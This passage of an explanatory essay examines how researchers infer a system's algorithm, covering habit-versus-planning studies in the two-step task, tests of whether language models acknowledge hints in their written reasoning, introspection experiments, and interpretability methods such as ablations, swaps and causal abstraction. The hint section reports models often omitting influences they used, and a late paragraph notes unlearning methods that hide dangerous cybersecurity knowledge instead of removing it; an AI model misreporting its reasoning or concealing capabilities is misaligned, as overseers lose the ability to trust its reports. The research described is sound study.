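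But the simple habit learner now seemed to be planning too. When the learner strongly prefers one symbol, that symbol is usually the better one, and the learner is likely to choose it again. After the better choice, 80 per cent of trials end in either a win on the usual screen or no win on the unusual one, the two outcomes that make a planner repeat its choice, compared with 20 per cent after the worse choice. So the learner tends to repeat its choice after the same outcomes as a planner, although it ignores which screen appeared. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by accounting in the analysis for whether each choice had been the better one.

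That correction does not help with a second kind of imitation. Suppose an animal learns four fixed responses. It chooses A after a win on screen 1 or no win on screen 2, and B after a win on screen 2 or no win on screen 1. These responses reproduce the planning column of the table exactly, but the animal never considers where its next choice will lead. A longer record of its choices would expose the fixed responses, because they depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's choices depend on several previous trials.

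A more sophisticated habit also passes that check. It uses several recent results to estimate which screen currently gives more reward, then chooses the symbol that goes with that screen. In the simulations, this strategy earned about as much as planning, and its choices looked very similar over many trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting complete models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. They doubted that most published human results came from such habits, because participants had instructions and did only a couple of hundred trials. Animals that train for months have much more opportunity to develop them.

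Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) later reported a similar case in mice in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. They analysed 181,323 trials from 18 mice, which looked for rewards at an upper and a lower port instead of on two screens. After some adjustments, a planning model and a model that tracked which port was currently better both matched the mice's choices, and they could not decide between the models from behaviour alone.

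The two models differed in what a mouse should expect. If a mouse tracks which port is better, a reward at the upper port should make it expect less from the lower one. The planning model learns about each port separately, so a reward at the upper port should not reduce what it expects from the lower one. Recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that responds when outcomes are better or worse than expected, supported tracking. The dopamine response on reaching one port was weaker if the mouse had just received a reward at the other.

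Researchers had similarly attributed planning to an artificial network they had trained to earn rewards in the two-step task, based on its choices and internal signals. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) examined how each result shifted such a network's preferences and found that it behaved much more like a system tracking which state was better.

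Occasionally reversing the links can block these imitations, as in the version of the task described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. When A starts leading mainly to screen 2, a fixed rule such as "after a win on screen 1 choose A" gives the wrong answer, whereas a planner can learn the new links and adjust. But reversals make the task harder. When Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tried them on people who had not been told how the task worked, most found it too complex.

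### How people do the task

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that people rarely discover planning on their own when the links are fixed. Of 67 healthy volunteers who were told nothing about the structure of a simplified two-step task, only 10 showed clear signs of planning by the third session of 300 trials. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan. Only one of the 16 who received no explanation did so.

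Better instructions can have an even larger effect. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) reports that people who received more detailed instructions mostly planned and showed little or no sign of simple habit. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* (Springer Nature Communities), the researchers had set out to study habits but got results that neither habit nor planning could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. Their simulations also showed that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner.

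Some of what looked like habit in the 2011 results may therefore have been confused planning. That explanation works less well for people who received no instructions. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tried three models of planners with mistaken beliefs, and all three fitted their participants' choices worse than the usual models did.

Choices that fit neither account can also distort the results. Earlier research had linked compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts to weaker planning in this task. In *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data by counting every sequence of up to four choices. People with more of these symptoms more often switched to the other symbol after winning on the usual screen, which neither habit nor planning explains. The researchers then simulated people who differed only in how often they made this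 switch. The standard analysis still found a significant link between symptoms and weaker planning in 86 per cent of 50 simulated datasets.

### Asking the system how it did the task

A tester can also ask the system to explain how it reached its answer. The more likely the system would be to give the same explanation after using a different method, the weaker the explanation is as evidence. This is why Claude's description of carrying the one was such weak evidence.

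Researchers can check a model's account of how it reached an answer when they know something that influenced that answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These measurements are uncertain, because when Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to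 12.9 percentage points.

A model's acknowledgement that it used a hint is much better evidence than its silence. Suppose a model never credits a hint it did not use, and a tester starts with a 50 per cent probability that it used a particular hint. If the model acknowledges the hint, the tester can be certain that it used it. If the model doesn't mention the hint, the probability falls only to 38 per cent for a model that acknowledges 39.7 per cent of the hints it uses, and to 9 per cent for one that acknowledges 89.9 per cent. The test covers only one known influence, so a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its method.

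Whether models have special access to their own workings is a separate question, and van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In one experiment they describe, a model learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. In another, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

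*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a more favourable result. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh several features in a decision by randomly chosen amounts, and the models then reported those weights accurately. But the models may have been recalling something stored during training rather than observing the decision as they made it.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity. The models might have detected the tampering itself, or only that something was unusual. The original experiment could not separate these explanations because every trial was either normal or tampered with. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with downloadable weights often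 reported tampering on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. This suggests that those four detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model from the original experiment, so either explanation could still account for its reports.

### What tests from outside can't settle

No matter how many trials a tester runs, infinitely many procedures will fit the results, and a comparison can rank only the ones someone has thought of. Ji-An and colleagues measured how much a list of candidates can leave out by training tiny networks, often with only one to four units, to predict individual animals' choices in the two-step task and similar ones. The networks predicted the choices better than over 30 established models, including versions of planning, habit and state tracking. They also revealed a pattern missing from all of those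 models. After a reward that followed an unusual transition, several rats and mice became nearly indifferent between the two options at the first step, whereas the models predicted that they would favour one.

A failure is just as ambiguous, because it may come from one faulty component in an otherwise sound procedure. Yetman's example is a traveller who has an accurate map of Toronto but lines it up with the compass backwards, and so reliably gets lost.

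To find the faulty part, a tester needs a second measurement that depends on fewer components. In the first session of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers' choices gave no clear sign that they knew where each option usually led. But the volunteers pressed the next key in 399 milliseconds on average when the usual option lit up, and in 514 milliseconds when the unusual one did. They had already begun to learn the links, although they were not yet using them to choose.

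## Can looking inside a network settle which algorithm it runs?

One program might work out 4 + 1 + 6 by adding 4 and 1 first, and another by adding 1 and 6 first. No test of their answers could tell them apart, but a researcher with access to a network's internal activity can look for the intermediate sum and change it.

### Probes, ablations and swaps

A probe gives the weakest evidence, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, Feucht and colleagues studied a language model that represented the months in a circle but used a different method to add them.

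An ablation gives stronger evidence, because a network that does worse without a component must depend on it somehow. But the dependence may have little to do with the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) switched off 12 selected neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. The model's preference for the right option fell by 27 per cent, while switching off 12 random neurons made almost no difference.

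The model needed the signal from the 12 neurons, but there was no sign that the signal carried any information about Paris. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so the model's dependence on them does not show that they hold its knowledge of capitals.

The strongest evidence comes from a matched swap. A researcher picks an algorithm and one of its intermediate values, then replaces the activity thought to hold that value with activity from a different run. The algorithm determines exactly what the output should become. But even a successful swap relies on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a review of the assumptions behind interpretability methods, notes that the new activity might set off parallel circuits that are normally dormant.

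### Working through a swap

Causal abstraction turns the matched swap into a definition. A network implements an algorithm if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states such that, for every matching pair of interventions,

translation of (network after its intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c, with one group of neurons holding a + b. She runs the network on 2 + 3 + 1 and records the group's activity. Then she runs it on 4 + 4 + 6 and overwrites the group's activity with the recording. If she is right, the network should now add 5 and 6 and return 11 instead of 14.

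But 11 is also the ordinary answer to 4 + 1 + 6, so a network that ignored these neurons would return it too. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't favor it over this alternative, because 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 are both 5. If the hypothesis is right and she uses the recording from 2 + 7 + 1 instead, the neurons should hold 9 and the output should be 15.

| What the neurons hold | Output after a swap from 2 + 3 + 1 | Output after a swap from 2 + 7 + 1 |
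|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 11 | 11 |
| Only a | 9 | 9 |
| Only b | 13 | 17 |
| b + c | 8 | 12 |
| The whole total | 6 | 10 |

The second swap gives a different output for each account in the table. The first still checks that the neurons hold the sum and not one of the numbers, since an output of 9 or 13 would refute the hypothesis.

A swap, like a behavioural test, is informative only when rival accounts predict different outputs. Seemingly irrelevant details can affect whether they do. If the recording came from 2 + 7 + 6, for example, the first and last accounts in the table would both predict 15.

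Randomly chosen swaps can make a wrong account of a network's algorithm look partly correct. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Suppose the swapped value is whether two random digits produce a carry. This value will be the same for two such pairs of digits 50.5 per cent of the time, so a network whose output didn't depend on the swapped activity would still score about 50 per cent.

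Under the formal definition of causal abstraction, a network either implements an algorithm or doesn't, with no intermediate scores. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), this makes it hard to use causal abstraction to reason about partial or imperfect explanations, which are the kind researchers usually have.

### What a faithfulness score measures

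A faithfulness score measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use a simple version that counts disagreements:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same answer

Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit that scores 0.96 on a related measure, which is based on how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

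A circuit's high faithfulness score is evidence about where a computation happens, but much weaker evidence about how it works. The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit, but identifying it as one explains nothing about the computation. Even finding a small, faithful circuit doesn't establish what its parts do.

A score near 1 can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose a network does column addition, and a researcher proposes a circuit in which each carry depends only on the two digits immediately to the right. The circuit fails when a carry has to pass through a column that totals 9. For 57 + 48, it would return 5 instead of 105. But such sums make up only 4.5 per cent of the pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the circuit would agree with the network on the other 95.5 per cent while getting the hardest part of the algorithm wrong.

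### Systems whose workings are known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple and Atari machines, as it ran three video games, and disabled its transistors one at a time.

Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out small, general operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need, but researchers who reasoned as they often do about brain injuries would call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. The methods found real regularities, but they did not reveal how the chip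 processes information.

This is a warning more about ablations and correlations than about swaps. None of the analyses tested whether the chip ran a specific algorithm, which a researcher could do by copying the contents of one of its registers from one run to another.

Researchers can also build neural networks with known algorithms. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, so a researcher can check whether a method recovers the program. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. For InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more natural networks to follow known circuits. Because this training rewarded the networks for responding correctly to matched swaps, they can test methods for finding circuits but can't independently test the swap itself.

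A network may also lose an algorithm that its designers built into it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with weights that carry out an explicit algorithm for recognizing textures. They point out that ordinary training can change such weights until the weights have no clear relation to the algorithm, so they limit how far the weights can move.

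### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, to compute "exclusive or", which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. Simple logic gates can compute this in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

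The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its answers with zero error. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 sets of correspondences that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

The totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm counts twice if it fits in two places. More seriously, two different algorithms both scored perfectly on matched swaps, the strongest of the usual tests.

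The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had only one reading. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, so networks that have to use their neurons efficiently may allow fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

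Yavuz found a related kind of ambiguity in language models. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", with Simba as an intermediate step. When Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B with their activity on a question about the film's main character, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons could be enough. In 17 of 28 such changes of answer across three models, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the neurons it changed are the only ones responsible. The models may still have used a single algorithm, since one algorithm may store its information in several places.

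Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling it, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs a further reason to choose one of them.

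### Matching any network to any algorithm

A network rarely holds a value in a neat group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that is given two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues could not find groups of neurons that held these results. They found the results only after rotating the network's activity, that is, describing it along new axes that each combine many neurons.

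They found the axes with distributed alignment search, which trains the translation between network and algorithm until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give. A rotation is a simple translation. A more flexible translation might find values that a rotation would miss, but it might also compute the right outputs itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limits on the translation, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

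- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The first three assumptions show why the match is possible. An unlimited translation can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from a layer's activity, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and supply whatever activity makes the network give that output.

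Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They trained translations for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

With a flexible enough translation, swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but it also passed the swap test at every earlier stage. These untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the practical problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. We also know for certain that they have not learned this algorithm.

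The results suggest two remedies. One is to restrict translations to linear ones, which include rotations. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The other is to test translations on names left out of their training. The flexible translation failed this test.

### A carry that the model doesn't use

Restricting researchers to simple translations does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B computes a carry when it adds two-digit numbers, using a linear translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping in the supposed "no carry" signal from the second sum should change the first answer to 81. After training, the translation reliably produced such changes, even on sums it had not been trained on.

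However, the model did not seem to use this signal. The translation had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One distinguishes sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and pushing the activity along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, down from 99.1 per cent. Later layers may have made up for some of the loss, but removing random directions had about as little effect.

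The researchers could also link the carry signal to changes other than ten, which no method of carrying would produce. An observer who relied only on the swaps would have wrongly credited the model with a step of column addition.

The same study suggests a way to catch such errors. If the model uses a value, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the direction that distinguishes the inputs should also be the one that changes the output. The two directions lined up for subjects and verbs but were at right angles for the false carry.

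### Does generalization separate good explanations from bad ones?

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. They hold that a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits, since the translation gives a researcher control over the network's outputs. But they argue that identifying such an algorithm often explains very little. People usually want to know what a system will do in new cases, not just explain the behaviour they have already seen, so a good explanation has to generalize.

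Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by deciding whether each pair matches. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work with arrows in place of faces. A translation contrived to fit the old cases gives no reason to expect success on new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which internal values found by linear translations helped predict how language models would handle variations on a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

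The failure on new names supports this reply, because it shows that the translation had only fitted its examples. But the choice of new cases matters. The same kind of translation succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

Generalization also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers everywhere. An adder that starts with a + b and one that starts with b + c will agree on every new sum. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there is almost nothing to generalize to except small amounts of noise. The false carry passed swaps on new sums, and only the removal test counted against it. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training. That might separate some of these cases, but they don't show that it would leave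 only one explanation.

So the reply gives a good reason to prefer some explanations to others, but it still does not show that passing a swap test identifies the network's algorithm. It also changes the question from whether the network runs an algorithm to whether describing it that way helps predict what it will do.

Researchers can still combine tests to make a strong case for one account over the rivals they have thought of. For instance, the evidence for the taxi model's internal map includes both the swaps and the finding that strengthening the model's position signal repaired most of its bad routes. In very small networks, researchers can use a proof of accuracy to check an explanation directly against the weights.

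### Readable neurons

Much of the trouble with translations arises because researchers thought single neurons were unreadable. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, supposing that a network short of space packs unrelated concepts together.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for the image model InceptionV1, one of the main sources of such examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent of them were. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

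Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to questions about two topics that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the Bible (John the Gospel writer). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

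These findings make it more plausible that labels such as "results between 150 and 180" describe something real about a neuron. They could also reduce the need for trained translations, and so the risk that a match comes from the translation rather than the network.

Knowing what each neuron does doesn't necessarily reveal the algorithm. Engineers can describe every transistor in the MOS 6502, but a list of those descriptions would not explain how the chip runs a game. The 28 neurons that do most of the adding in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B look like narrow rules until someone works out that they turn dials together. Labels for neurons mostly describe what Marr called the level of implementation. Much interpretability research is concentrated at that level, as He and colleagues found. Readable neurons don't guarantee a unique explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found their thousands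 of readings by treating single neurons as logic gates.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a model needs only a small share of its neurons at a time. In their test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping only the most active 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the parts selected for each token raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so as models grow, it may get harder to explain how their neurons work together, even if every neuron has a clear label.

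Examining neurons can still help correct mistakes about what a model has learned. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who saw only the model's failed answers would conclude that the knowledge was gone, which would be under-attribution.

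Questions about a network's behavior don't always require a full account of its algorithm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from decomposing whole models to nearer-term safety work, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular incident. Showing that one piece of information influenced one action may be enough to explain such an incident.
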